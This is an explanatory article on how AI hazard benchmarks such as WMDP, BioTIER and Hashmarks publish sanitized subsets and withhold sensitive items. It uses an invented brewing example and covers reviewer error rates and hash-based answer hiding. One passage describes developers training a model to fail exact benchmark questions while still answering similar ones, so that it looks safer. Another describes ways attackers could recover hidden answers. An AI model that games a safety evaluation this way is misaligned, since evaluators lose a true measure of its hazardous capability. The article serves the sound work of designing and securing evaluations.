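# Partial release of hazard benchmarks: publishing a sanitized subset and withholding the most sensitive items

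## What a hazard benchmark contains and which parts can be withheld

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that measures an AI system's knowledge or skill relevant to causing mass harm, most often with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Testers give the system each question, mark its answers against a key and report the share it got right. The questions themselves could help someone who is planning an attack, so some developers publish only a portion of them, or publish them with some content removed, and keep the rest private.

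Companies that build AI models run these tests to find out what a new model could help an attacker do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Independent evaluators run such tests too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, assesses some models before release under its published rules, *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. Researchers who work on safeguards also use hazard benchmarks. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team filtered text on dangerous biology out of a model's training data, then used a benchmark to measure how much of the knowledge the model had picked up anyway.

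The running example here is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presented 4,157 four-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They are proxy questions, meaning that they cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge and usually goes with it. The benchmark was intended both to measure hazardous knowledge in a model and to test methods of unlearning, which remove knowledge from a model after training.

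According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. GPT-4, the strongest model in their paper, answered 82% of the biology questions and 52% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from the public set because these contained sensitive information. Later papers give smaller totals for the public set. *SciHazard* (2026) lists 3,668 WMDP questions, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists 1,273 in biology. Anyone comparing two WMDP scores has to check that they come from the same version.

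### The parts of an item

An item is one question or task together with everything that belongs to it. The example below is an invented item about home brewing.

| Part | The invented item |
|---|---|
| Question | A brewer moves an ale from 20 °C to 8 °C on the second day of fermentation. The sugar reading then stops falling, well above its target. What is the most likely cause? |
| Options | A. The yeast has gone dormant in the cold. B. The yeast has eaten all the sugar. C. Too much light has reached the beer. D. The hops have killed the yeast. |
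| Answer key | A |
| Explanation | Ale yeast slows down and sinks when it gets much colder than its working range. The sugar is still there, so warming the beer and stirring up the yeast will usually restart fermentation. |
| Image | A chart of the daily sugar readings, flat from day two |
| Topic label | Fermentation; troubleshooting; intermediate skill |
| Model results | Model P: right in 10 runs out of 10. Model Q: right in 3 out of 10. |

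A benchmark question can reveal information even without its answer. If brewing were dangerous, a malicious beginner could learn from a question about a stalled fermentation that fermentations can stall, that a drop in temperature may be involved, and that an expert thought the problem worth asking about. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), a proposal for testing models on sensitive subjects, treats this as an attention hazard, meaning harm that comes from pointing people towards a subject, even with the sensitive details left out. It cites reporting that one group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly voiced concern about how easy they were to produce. That evidence concerns public warnings from officials, which reach a much larger audience than exam questions, but the mechanism could be the same.

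A four-option question narrows the answer to four candidates, and adding the key gives a beginner an expert-checked fact and three plausible mistakes to avoid. Some formats reveal more per item. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test has four to ten statements, any number of which may be correct, so the key to a ten-statement question shows which of ten separate claims are correct.

Readers learn the most from the explanation. A beginner who knows only that the answer is A can name the fault in this one beer, but the explanation also gives the mechanism and the remedy, which apply to other beers. The explanation is also the easiest part to withhold, because nobody needs it to score a multiple-choice item. Rubrics for open-ended questions are harder to withhold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes biology questions paired with detailed rubrics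 that a language model uses to grade the answers. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, so publishing it comes close to publishing a model answer, but without it nobody can score the question in the same way.

Images matter because some practical knowledge is visual. A brewer recognises a stalled fermentation partly by looking at it, and a picture shows this better than a paragraph. Images are also hard to drop, because 172 of the 279 virology questions need one. The Beam team ran a text-only version of the test and could use only the other 107.

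A single topic label is almost useless to an attacker, but a full list shows what to study, and the number of questions under each label shows which topics the experts wanted to emphasize. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces 542 prompts that test whether models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones. Each prompt's labels include its theme, the type of biological agent and an estimate of the asker's technical skill. Model results can be sensitive too. In the brewing example, a beginner who sees the results line knows to ask Model P. In *BioTIER*, a single theme made up 42–45% of the prompts wrongly answered by the four models that refused dangerous prompts most reliably, and most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in that theme. The paper reports this gap but doesn't name the theme.

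Study-guide risk is the risk that a published question set teaches an attacker facts or shows which facts matter. The facts are mostly in the answer key, explanations and images. It is mostly the questions and labels that show which facts matter, so removing every answer addresses only the first part of the risk.

### Danger and contamination

Besides keeping items from attackers, authors withhold them to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination raises a model's score without raising its ability. If the yeast item and its answer key are on the open web, a model may learn to match that wording with the letter A without understanding any more about beer. Learning the same fact from a brewing manual is not contamination, because the model then has the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

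*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) withholds the full dataset for its test set, VirBench. The stated reason is that the data could leak into training data, which would let models retrieve or memorise the answers. Researchers can get the full dataset by writing to request it, which would be too weak a safeguard for material thought to be dangerous.

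The two reasons call for withholding different items. A hazard-withheld set contains items that authors keep private because they judge the content dangerous. A random holdout contains items that they choose at random and keep private so that testers can compare scores on them with scores on the other items. Suppose a brewery writes 200 questions. It withholds 20 about its secret house yeast because rivals would profit from them, then withholds another 20 chosen at random from the remaining 180. If a model scores 90% on the 160 published questions and 60% on the random 20, the brewery has good grounds to suspect that the model was trained on the published questions, because chance rarely produces so wide a gap between two samples from the same pool. A score of 60% on the yeast questions would not give it those grounds, because those questions may be harder or the model's training data may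 not cover that yeast.

Withholding questions at random also doesn't reliably protect the sensitive ones. If the brewery withheld 20 of the 200 questions at random to protect its house yeast, it would on average withhold two of the 20 sensitive ones and publish the other 18.

Training-data contamination and the spread of hazardous information also have different remedies. A canary string is a unique text marker that authors place in a dataset so that developers can filter copies out of training data or detect them there, but it doesn't stop people from reading the dataset. SecureBio's rules address the two problems separately. It withholds material that would be hazardous to spread, and for contamination it adds canary strings, maintains holdout sets and regularly checks whether models do noticeably better on items outside those sets.

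Developers may also want a low score on a hazard benchmark. Accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a developer who has the items could make the model look safer than it is by training it to fail or refuse those exact questions while still answering similar ones. To prevent this, when SecureBio runs private tests for companies, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall statistics, so that the companies cannot tune a model on particular tasks.

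### The range of release choices

The most open approach is to publish every item whole. The next most open is to publish a sanitized subset, which is what remains of a benchmark after its authors remove or edit the items they judge most sensitive. WMDP is an example. If the brewery did the same, it would publish the stalled-ale item with its answer options and key, and withhold all 20 house-yeast items.

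Authors can also publish every item with part of it removed. One way is to publish questions without keys or explanations, for example describing a stalled ale without giving the cause. Bricman's proposal is a version of this in which testers can check a guess against a scrambled form of the answer. Another way is to publish edited templates, which remove details from the question itself, as in "a brewer moves BEER from TEMPERATURE 1 to TEMPERATURE 2." *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) uses placeholders for restricted entities, materials and operating parameters in its public scenario descriptions. Templates show outsiders how the test was built, but outsiders cannot run it.

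Gated access leaves the items unchanged but limits them to people or organisations that have passed vetting and accepted conditions. Marshall and colleagues offer their data on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants who took the tests agreed not to share the questions outside the study.

In a results-only release, the public sees scores but no test items. SecureBio runs a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures. Readers can follow the trend, but for the tests SecureBio keeps private, they have to rely on its description of the questions. Under complete secrecy, the most restrictive option, a developer tests its own model and publishes neither questions nor scores.

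Most benchmarks combine these approaches. A team can publish a sanitized subset without explanations, share the rest with vetted laboratories, and publish only an average score for the most sensitive items.

### The case for publishing and the case against

Li and colleagues wrote WMDP because developers' own evaluations of dangerous capabilities were private, which they thought limited scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse. They also objected that the private tests examined only a few specific routes to harm, so a good result gave no assurance about the others. The lack of a public benchmark also held back research on unlearning, since nobody could show that a method removed hazardous knowledge without an agreed way to measure that knowledge. Their own unlearning method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its score on a general knowledge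 test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Because the questions are public, other groups can repeat that measurement or try to improve on the result. *Deep Ignorance* describes the biology questions as widely used for testing safeguards and cites four studies as examples.

Bricman, writing a few months before WMDP came out, worried that a conventional benchmark on bioterrorism, with answers printed beside the questions, would be a "veritable compendium" on the subject, in effect a public list of frequently asked questions for attackers. But he also thought that compulsory closed evaluations might stifle development and erode trust.

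The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Li and colleagues accept that a dataset of sensitive information would make attackers more capable. The Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* says that the public set leaves out the questions that reviewers found especially hazardous. Li and colleagues answer the compendium objection by changing the questions. They publish questions about neighbouring knowledge, with the answers, and withhold those about the core. Bricman would instead keep the dangerous questions in the benchmark and hide the answers.

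The WMDP approach only partly addresses his objection. Li and colleagues defend some of their more sensitive biology topics by arguing that a low-skilled person could easily find most of the material online. But the benchmark still spares the reader the work of collecting the facts and checking them, which experts have already done. The further the published questions are from the knowledge an attacker needs, the less work they save him, but if they are too far from it, the test no longer measures anything of interest.

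## How authors decide which items are too sensitive to publish

Li and colleagues settled much of what WMDP would publish before anyone wrote a question, by starting from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker could obtain a weapon and where an AI system might help. In the biology model, the attacker thinks of a threat, designs, builds and tests it, learns from the results and releases it. The cybersecurity model runs from scouting the target to keeping control of a hacked machine, and the chemistry model from buying materials to using the weapon. The writers then drew up questions that an attacker might face at these stages.

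WMDP also divides knowledge into three hazard levels: green, yellow and red. Green knowledge is general, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell's energy. Red knowledge, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, would directly help someone carry out an attack. Yellow knowledge lies between the two and is expert material that an attacker would probably need along the way. WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge. By analogy, if a brewery's secret recipe were red, the fact that yeast turns sugar into alcohol would be green, and the fact that ale yeast goes dormant in the cold would be yellow.

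A yellow question can be a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something dangerous. A precursor covers an earlier step towards it. Research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the design of new ones, so Li and colleagues expect that removing knowledge of that research from a model will also remove much of its knowledge about designing new pathogens. A neighbour belongs to the same topic as the dangerous item but is milder. Some chemistry topics contain questions of very different hazard, and there the writers kept their questions just below the level they considered too hazardous to publish. A component covers one part of something dangerous. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of infecting machines, and a question can cover just one of these.

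Li and colleagues excluded some topics before anyone wrote questions. They accept that a public benchmark cannot even list every area of biology with both peaceful and hostile uses, and they consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to cover. Their only questions on the release of pandemic agents are about historical weapons programmes and attacks. They also left out most defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, but this was because a model that had unlearned it would be less useful to honest people.

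Domain experts then reviewed the finished questions and flagged any they considered sensitive, based on their own views of the risks. The authors immediately dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional domain experts examined each question in those subjects. The cybersecurity questions did not get this extra check. Finally, outside lawyers helped the authors assess the set against US export-control rules.

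The 122 biology questions that failed the review were about 7% of those written, if the 1,520 in the original release are the ones that passed. They were kept as a private test, and two models scored about as well on it as on the public questions.

### Tiers for prompts and tiers for data

BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, has a more detailed sorting scheme. Marshall and colleagues define three risk sets by how much harm the knowledge could do, how easily someone could misuse it, and how much scientists need it. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt was included only after three rounds of expert review that ended in consensus.

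The Catastrophe Avoidance set has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, and the authors want models to refuse them for everyone except specially vetted safety researchers. The Biomedical DURC set has 149 prompts on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could use to cause harm. Models should answer these only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. The Related Biology set has 144 harmless prompts that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes deliberately cover general or well-known information about risky subjects, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything that mentions a virus.

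These sets determine what a model should answer but don't affect which prompts SecureBio publishes. None of the three sets is public. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the benchmark is available only by gated request. Everyone else can see a tracker of model scores and the nine sample prompts printed in the paper, three from each set. The harmless set, Related Biology, could presumably go online without helping an attacker, but Marshall and colleagues worry that developers with access to the benchmark could train their models on it, which is a reason to keep that set private too.

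In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics, and level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on variants in which such traits are stronger than in the natural virus.

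Access gets harder with each level. The data provider would log and monitor users at level 1, verify who they are at level 2, approve each use at level 3 and screen applicants in advance at level 4. At the top two levels, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and could not take a copy of the data.

| | WMDP | BioTIER | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authors sort | Exam questions | Prompts put to a model | Biological datasets |
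| Tiers | Green, yellow, red | Catastrophe Avoidance, Biomedical DURC, Related Biology | Levels 0 to 4 |
| Basis for the tier | How close the knowledge is to an attack | Possible harm, ease of misuse, scientific need | What a model could learn from the data |
| Who gets the material | Anyone, except for the questions removed in review | Vetted applicants, for all three sets | Anyone at level 0; fewer people at each level above |

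Researchers can test the data levels directly, which is an advantage over the other two schemes. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of training. Both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the same authors later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting their sequences. So anyone who doubts that a type of data belongs at a high level can train one model with it and one without it, then compare them. Benchmark authors have no equally easy test, because they are worried about what a human reader would learn.

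### What one flag costs and what it catches

WMDP removed a question if it received even one flag. The published description of the extra biology and chemistry check gives no rule for cases where the two experts disagreed, so the calculation here assumes that one flag was enough there too. The error rates used in the calculation are invented.

Suppose a brewery has 1,000 questions, of which 980 are harmless and 20 would reveal its secrets. Three reviewers read every question without conferring, and the brewery publishes only the questions that all three pass. Each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the harmless questions and misses 30% of the dangerous ones. The probability that all three pass a harmless question is 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the brewery withholds 5.9% of its harmless questions. The probability that all three miss a dangerous question is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

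| Rule for withholding a question | Harmless questions lost, of 980 | Dangerous questions published, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who flags it | 20 (2%) | 6 (30%) |
| Three reviewers, at least one flags it | 58 (5.9%) | 0.5 (2.7%) |
| Three reviewers, at least two flag it | 1 (0.1%) | 4.3 (21.6%) |
| Three reviewers, all flag it | 0 | 13.1 (65.7%) |

If the brewery requires one flag instead of two, it loses about 56 more harmless questions and stops about four more dangerous ones. That is roughly 15 harmless questions for each dangerous one, so the one-flag rule is better whenever publishing a dangerous question does more than 15 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. This is easy to accept for knowledge that could help start a pandemic, but less obvious for a routine hacking technique, which may be one justification for WMDP's lighter review of its cybersecurity questions.

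A strict review can make the public set easier as well as smaller, because reviewers are most likely to wrongly flag harmless questions that are close to dangerous ones. Those questions are also the most informative about whether a model has the dangerous knowledge, so the number of questions removed somewhat understates the harm to the benchmark.

The 2.7% figure is correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. They probably trained in similar fields and read the same journals, so they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 15 of the brewery's 20 dangerous questions are obvious, and each reviewer misses one in ten of them. The other five look innocent to anyone with conventional brewing training, and each reviewer misses nine in ten of those. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. But the probability that all three miss an innocent-looking question is 0.9 × 0.9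 × 0.9, or 73%, so the brewery can expect to publish 3.7 of its 20 dangerous questions (18%) instead of 0.5 (2.7%).

Reviewers tend to miss the same items whenever some dangerous items are harder to spot than others. If m is the probability that a reviewer misses a given item, the share that gets past three reviewers is the average of m³ over all the dangerous items. That average is larger than the cube of the average m unless every item is equally hard to spot. If each reviewer misses 30% of the dangerous items and all three miss the same ones, the full 30% gets through. But shared mistakes also reduce the number of harmless items withheld. If all three reviewers wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless items, only that 2% is withheld.

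Adding reviewers of the same kind helps little. A fourth with the same education would reduce the number of questions the brewery expects to leak only from 3.7 to 3.3, while a fourth from another field who caught half of the innocent-looking questions would reduce it to 1.8. It also helps if reviewers commit to their answers before they talk to each other. WMDP's experts each worked from their own view of the risks, which should have made their mistakes less alike, and BioTIER's reviewers judged prompts independently. Authors could estimate the real error rates by mixing in some questions whose status is already settled and counting how many the reviewers get wrong.

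### When experts disagree

Reviewers have no shared scale for measuring danger. Marshall and colleagues concede that their sorting involves subjective judgement about where the thresholds lie. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts the capabilities of biological AI into risk tiers, but it describes them as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system.

WMDP includes public questions on reverse genetics (methods of reconstructing viruses) and on ways around the screening of DNA orders. BioTIER places reverse genetics in its middle set and the evasion of screening in its most dangerous one. SecureBio staff helped write both papers, so the difference is not a dispute between rival groups. The two are also compatible in principle, because a topic can contain both mild and dangerous questions, and BioTIER covers what a model should explain to a stranger,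 which can reveal far more than an exam question does. Still, someone who used BioTIER's themes to decide what to publish would have withheld much of what WMDP released.

The one-flag rule doesn't require reviewers to agree, so the most cautious reviewer can withhold any question in the set. If one of the brewery's three reviewers flagged 20% of harmless questions instead of 2%, with the other two still at 2%, the share of harmless questions withheld would rise from 5.9% to 23%.

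Bloomfield and colleagues prefer objective rules to individual judgement, so that similar cases get similar treatment. They criticise US research policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because different people will answer differently. Yet they define their own levels 1 to 4 by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to enable, though they treat those definitions as a first draft. They want Congress to create an independent board to write exact rules naming the virus families, types of data and quantities at each level. They also want decisions to have a deadline and scientists to have a right of appeal.

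Such a rule would be hard to write for exam questions, as BioTIER's data show. The simplest objective rule is to withhold anything about an organism or toxin on an official control list. Marshall and colleagues tagged the prompts that involve such agents and found 82 among the 249 in the most dangerous set and 92 among the 149 in the middle set. A rule based on the list would therefore have released two-thirds of the most dangerous prompts and withheld most of the middle set. Much of the danger evidently comes from what the prompt asks for, which takes an expert to judge.

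A better way to handle disagreement among reviewers is to add a middle tier. Authors can share disputed items with vetted researchers and withhold entirely only those that most reviewers flag. Some researchers can then still use a harmless question placed in the middle tier, so overly cautious reviewing does less harm to research.

### Harmless items that add up

WMDP's experts and BioTIER's reviewers judged items one at a time, but a reader gets them all together. For example, a brewery might publish three questions, each revealing one fact: which laboratory keeps its yeast, the temperature at which the yeast does best, or how long the beer stands before bottling. A reviewer could reasonably approve each question, even though the three together reveal most of the recipe.

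Component questions are especially exposed to this, because people write them by breaking something dangerous into parts. Good coverage improves the test but adds to the problem, because a more complete set would teach readers more if it leaked. Marshall and colleagues, for example, checked their prompts for gaps with the help of AI models and commissioned more where they found any.

It would be impractical for reviewers to also check every combination of questions, because the 1,520 biology questions in the original WMDP release form more than 1.1 million pairs and about 584 million groups of three.

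Reviewers can return to the threat model, sort the questions by attack step, and read each step's questions together to judge how far a reader could get with them. If the questions cover every step, the authors can withhold one step, which leaves every combination that depends on it incomplete. WMDP contains almost nothing about the release of pandemic agents, and this omission works partly in the same way. The protection is limited because the missing step may be in a textbook or another benchmark, and two teams that withhold different steps could together publish the whole chain.

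Another reply is that a human beginner, like a high-scoring model, may lack the skill to put the facts together in the right order. This defence is weaker now that an attacker can give the whole public set to a capable AI model and ask how the pieces fit together, although a well-guarded model should refuse.

The data levels have a similar weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs the more restricted kinds of data, such as measurements of what a virus does, to acquire the more dangerous abilities. But they note that several existing models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. They say the framework will need revision if enough low-level data can substitute for a small amount of high-level data. They would therefore let the rules account for the quantity of data, and they suggest that providers watch for users who request unusual combinations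 of datasets. Benchmark authors can do that too, but only if they gate access, because nobody can monitor what people do with a public download.

### No recall after publication

Publishing a dangerous item by mistake is irreversible, unlike withholding a harmless one, which can be released later. According to a copy of WMDP's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, WMDP corrected formatting errors in its public questions and removed some of the cybersecurity questions in April 2024, after release. The removals may partly explain why later papers count fewer questions. Whatever the reason for them, anyone who had downloaded the earlier files could keep the deleted questions.

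A correct decision about whether to publish an item can become wrong later. Some critics of knowledge tests argue that the real obstacle for an attacker is getting materials and equipment. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues answer that this obstacle may shrink as laboratories automate and outside contractors do more of the work. That is a good argument for testing knowledge, but it also means that a question that was safe to publish in 2024, because few readers could act on the answer, may become less safe. Marshall and colleagues likewise describe their risk sets as a snapshot that will need periodic review. They can act on such a review more easily than Li and colleagues can, because they still control who gets the prompts.

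Publishing WMDP's yellow questions reveals which facts experts selected, even though many of the biology questions come from open-access papers. The usual argument that yellow questions limit the damage therefore applies only to the individual facts.

It is safer to decide before release and to release slowly. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues focus on new data and propose that scientists classify a dataset before collecting it. Benchmark authors could similarly share new questions with vetted researchers for a year, ask them to report any that seem more sensitive in use than they did in review, and then publish the rest. This would delay outside research on the questions, and the vetted group would have to keep them private in the meantime. Restrictions can also loosen when circumstances change. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift theirs for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak,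 because doctors and vaccine researchers then need the data more than anyone else.

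## Publishing questions without answers or explanations

An author with doubts about an item can keep the question and delete the explanation, the answer key or some of the details, instead of dropping the item. The table shows what is left of the stalled-ale item after each cut.

| What the brewery publishes | What a beginner learns | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, options, key and explanation | The cause, the mechanism and the remedy | Test and mark any model |
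| Question, options and key | The cause of this one fault | Test and mark any model |
| Question and options | Four possible causes, one of them right | Collect a model's answers, but not mark them |
| Question alone | That an ale can stall after a move to the cold | Collect answers in the model's own words, but not mark them |
| Template with blanks | That brewers test each other on changes of temperature | Nothing, until someone fills in the blanks |

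Deleting the explanation hides the method, which carries over to other beers. But if the answer key is still published, the explanation is easier to recover. Anyone can give a chatbot the question and the correct answer and ask why it is correct, and explaining a known answer is usually easier than finding it. The chatbot may give a plausible but false reason, so deleting the explanation still hides something, though probably less than when people had to use a library.

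Deleting the answer key hides which option is correct, but the questions and all their options stay public. If a question has four equally likely options, finding the right one takes two yes-or-no answers, so its key holds two bits of information. The keys to all 1,520 biology questions in the original WMDP release total 3,040 bits, or 380 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

A reader who can get help from a model is missing even less information. If the model answers a share p of four-option questions correctly, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/3) bits per question. GPT-4 answered 82% of the WMDP biology questions correctly in 2024, which leaves just under one bit per question. A model that answered 95% correctly would leave 0.37 bits.

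The number of bits in an answer key measures a reader's uncertainty about the answers, not the harm that revealing them could do. Learning whether yeast is dormant or dead provides at most two bits, but it determines whether a brewer warms the beer or pours it away. Benchmark authors can still make a withheld key hide more information by changing the question format. A question with ten statements, any number of which may be correct, has 1,024 possible keys, or 10 bits. A question whose answer could be any of 100,000 technical terms has nearly 17 bits.

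### Answers that testers can check but not read

Without an answer key, outsiders cannot mark a model's answers. Hashmarks, Bricman's 2023 proposal, lets them do so without the correct answers being published. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. Websites check passwords by storing a hash of each one and comparing it with the hash of whatever the user types. A thief who copies the database therefore doesn't get the passwords.

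The procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and the hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, then any question on which their hashes differ.
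4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, each with the hash of its answer.
5. A tester puts a question to a model, hashes the reply together with the question, and compares the result with the published hash. If the two match, the model was right.

Suppose the brewery's house yeast is called Marlow 17, and the hash of that answer begins with 7b1e. If a model replies "Marlow 17", its reply has the same hash and is marked correct. The auditor never reads the name, but can tell that the brewers agree because the hashes of their answers are identical.

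Experts hash each answer together with its question so that an attacker can't hash a dictionary of brewing terms once and use it to look up every answer in the benchmark. The same answer gives a different hash when the question changes, so the attacker has to hash the dictionary again for every question.

### Recovering the answers by guessing

An attacker who cannot reverse a hash can still guess the answer by hashing candidates until one matches. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function. One setting he suggests takes about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary processor and needs enough memory to make specialised chips less useful. The table gives the longest time an attacker would need for one question on one core.

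| Form of the answer | Possible answers | At one second each | At one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Any combination of ten statements | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| One term from a list | 100,000 | 28 hours | 69 days |

No practical delay can protect a four-option question. Even at a minute per guess, one core would recover the answers to all 1,520 WMDP biology questions in a little over four days. Bricman accepts this and tells benchmark authors to avoid questions with few possible answers. A long list of possible answers gives more protection, but an attacker who split the guesses across 64 cores could still try 100,000 terms in about 26 hours at the same speed. The delay also slows honest testers, since marking one answer to each of 1,000 questions would keep a core busy for about 17 hours.

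A language model greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs, because it can put the likeliest candidates first. If the right term is among its first 100 guesses, the attacker finds it in under two hours at the slow setting, and the match confirms that it is right. Bricman concedes that this confirmation would be of some use to bad actors. He replies that a hashmark only has to make the answers harder to recover than they would be by other routes, and that a model which succeeds after a few tries must already have contained some of the knowledge. The second reply is weak, because a person with 100 guesses, one of them right, can do little with them until he checks them against the hash.

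Bricman also considers a future scheme that would reveal only how many answers were right. An attacker could still check a single answer by changing it and submitting the whole set again. If the total falls, the old answer was correct. An evaluator that runs the tests itself and keeps the solutions from developers, as SecureBio does for its private tests, could refuse to rerun a set that differs by one answer, but if the scheme is a public download, nobody can stop an attacker from resubmitting.

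### Correct answers in the wrong words

Changing a single character changes the whole hash, so "Marlow-17" fails if the expected answer is "Marlow 17". Testers can agree on rules for capitals and punctuation, but they cannot anticipate every synonym. "The yeast went dormant" and "the cold stopped the yeast" are both good answers to the stalled-ale question, but a hashmark would accept at most one of them. The question would probably never get into a hashmark anyway, because the experts would phrase their answers differently and the auditor would mistake this for disagreement.

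Marking with a rubric is more tolerant, but the marker needs to see the rubric. For World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare specialist knowledge, the *Beam Model Technical Report* used three language models to compare each reply with an expert's rubric and took the majority verdict.

Bricman therefore restricts hashmarks to questions with one narrow answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, and he also wants the answer to be obscure. It is hard to meet both conditions. A thing usually has a standard name because someone has listed it, and an attacker can use the same list for a dictionary attack. Multiple-choice letters suit exact matching, but they are the easiest answers to guess. Practical troubleshooting questions don't fit the scheme, because their answers are diagnoses a sentence or two long.

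Readable questions attract attention, and Bricman worries that conspicuously hiding the answers could also make people more eager to find them. He proposes adding many less sensitive questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% by correctly answering only the others, or 10% by correctly answering only the dangerous ones. He calls both cases extremely unlikely, but milder versions would also be misleading.

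He also suggests releasing questions in stages, with the correct answers to one stage unlocking the next. This would hide the later questions from beginners and from any tester whose model got stuck. If each stage held one question, a model that answered 80% of questions correctly would have about an 11% chance of clearing ten stages with its first answers. Testers would learn little about what the model knew beyond the stage where it stopped.

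### Templates with placeholders

Zhu and colleagues plan to release BioDisclose as templates with placeholders. The benchmark measures how much technical detail a model gives away when asked for help with prohibited biomedical work. They built 480 prompts from 24 scenarios and wrote a program that grades each reply as a refusal, general concepts, technical detail or a complete workflow.

Under the plan of July 2026, anyone will be able to get abstract descriptions of the 24 scenarios, the prompt templates with placeholders, the grading rules, the code and the overall results. The original high-risk prompts, the operational details of each scenario and the most complete model replies will stay under controlled access. Researchers who want them should state their purpose, their institution and how they will handle the data, and may receive only the part they need.

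Readers can reproduce the statistics from the public material if it includes the grades, which the plan allows Zhu and colleagues to release separately from the text of the replies. Zhu and colleagues calculate margins of error from the 24 scenarios instead of treating the 480 prompts as independent, because the 20 prompts built from each scenario are versions of the same request. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave technical detail or more in reply to 36.7% of the prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 24.8% to 49.0%. Anyone with the grades and the scenario numbers can check that interval without seeing the prompts.

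To test a new model, researchers would have to fill in the blanks themselves, which would create a different benchmark. In the template about moving a beer between two temperatures, one laboratory might write 20 °C and 8 °C, which stalls the ale, and another 20 °C and 18 °C, which probably does nothing. Their scores would not be comparable with each other or with the original results. A laboratory without biosecurity expertise might also fill the blanks with something harmless and wrongly conclude that a model discloses dangerous information. A laboratory that fills them accurately would produce a sensitive document that it then has to protect.

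Readers would also struggle to check the grading. By the published counts, the program graded 1,534 of the five systems' 2,400 replies as refusals or general concepts, 809 as technical detail and 57 as complete workflows. Zhu and colleagues would generally share the first group after routine screening, edit the second where necessary and withhold the third from open release. But the program checks for quantities, materials and ordered steps, which editing removes. An outsider who ran it on an edited reply could get a lower grade than the published one, even if the published grade was right.

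In a sample of 250 replies, the program gave the same grade as human reviewers 91.2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that its most consequential errors lay near the boundary between general concepts and technical detail. Outside checks would be most useful there, but the editing starts at the same point, so a sceptic would need the controlled files to inspect those cases.

Even publishing everything would not make the whole study repeatable. Zhu and colleagues tested commercial systems, whose owners can change the model, the hidden instructions or the filters without changing the product's name. A later researcher with all 480 original prompts could therefore get different results, so the placeholders reduce reproducibility somewhat less than they seem to.

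### Can a capable model fill in the answers?

The main objection to withholding answer keys is that an attacker can ask a good model for the missing answers. This objection is harder to apply to the Virology Capabilities Test, because its authors tried to exclude answers that people could look up. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems in their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio had also excluded a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous.

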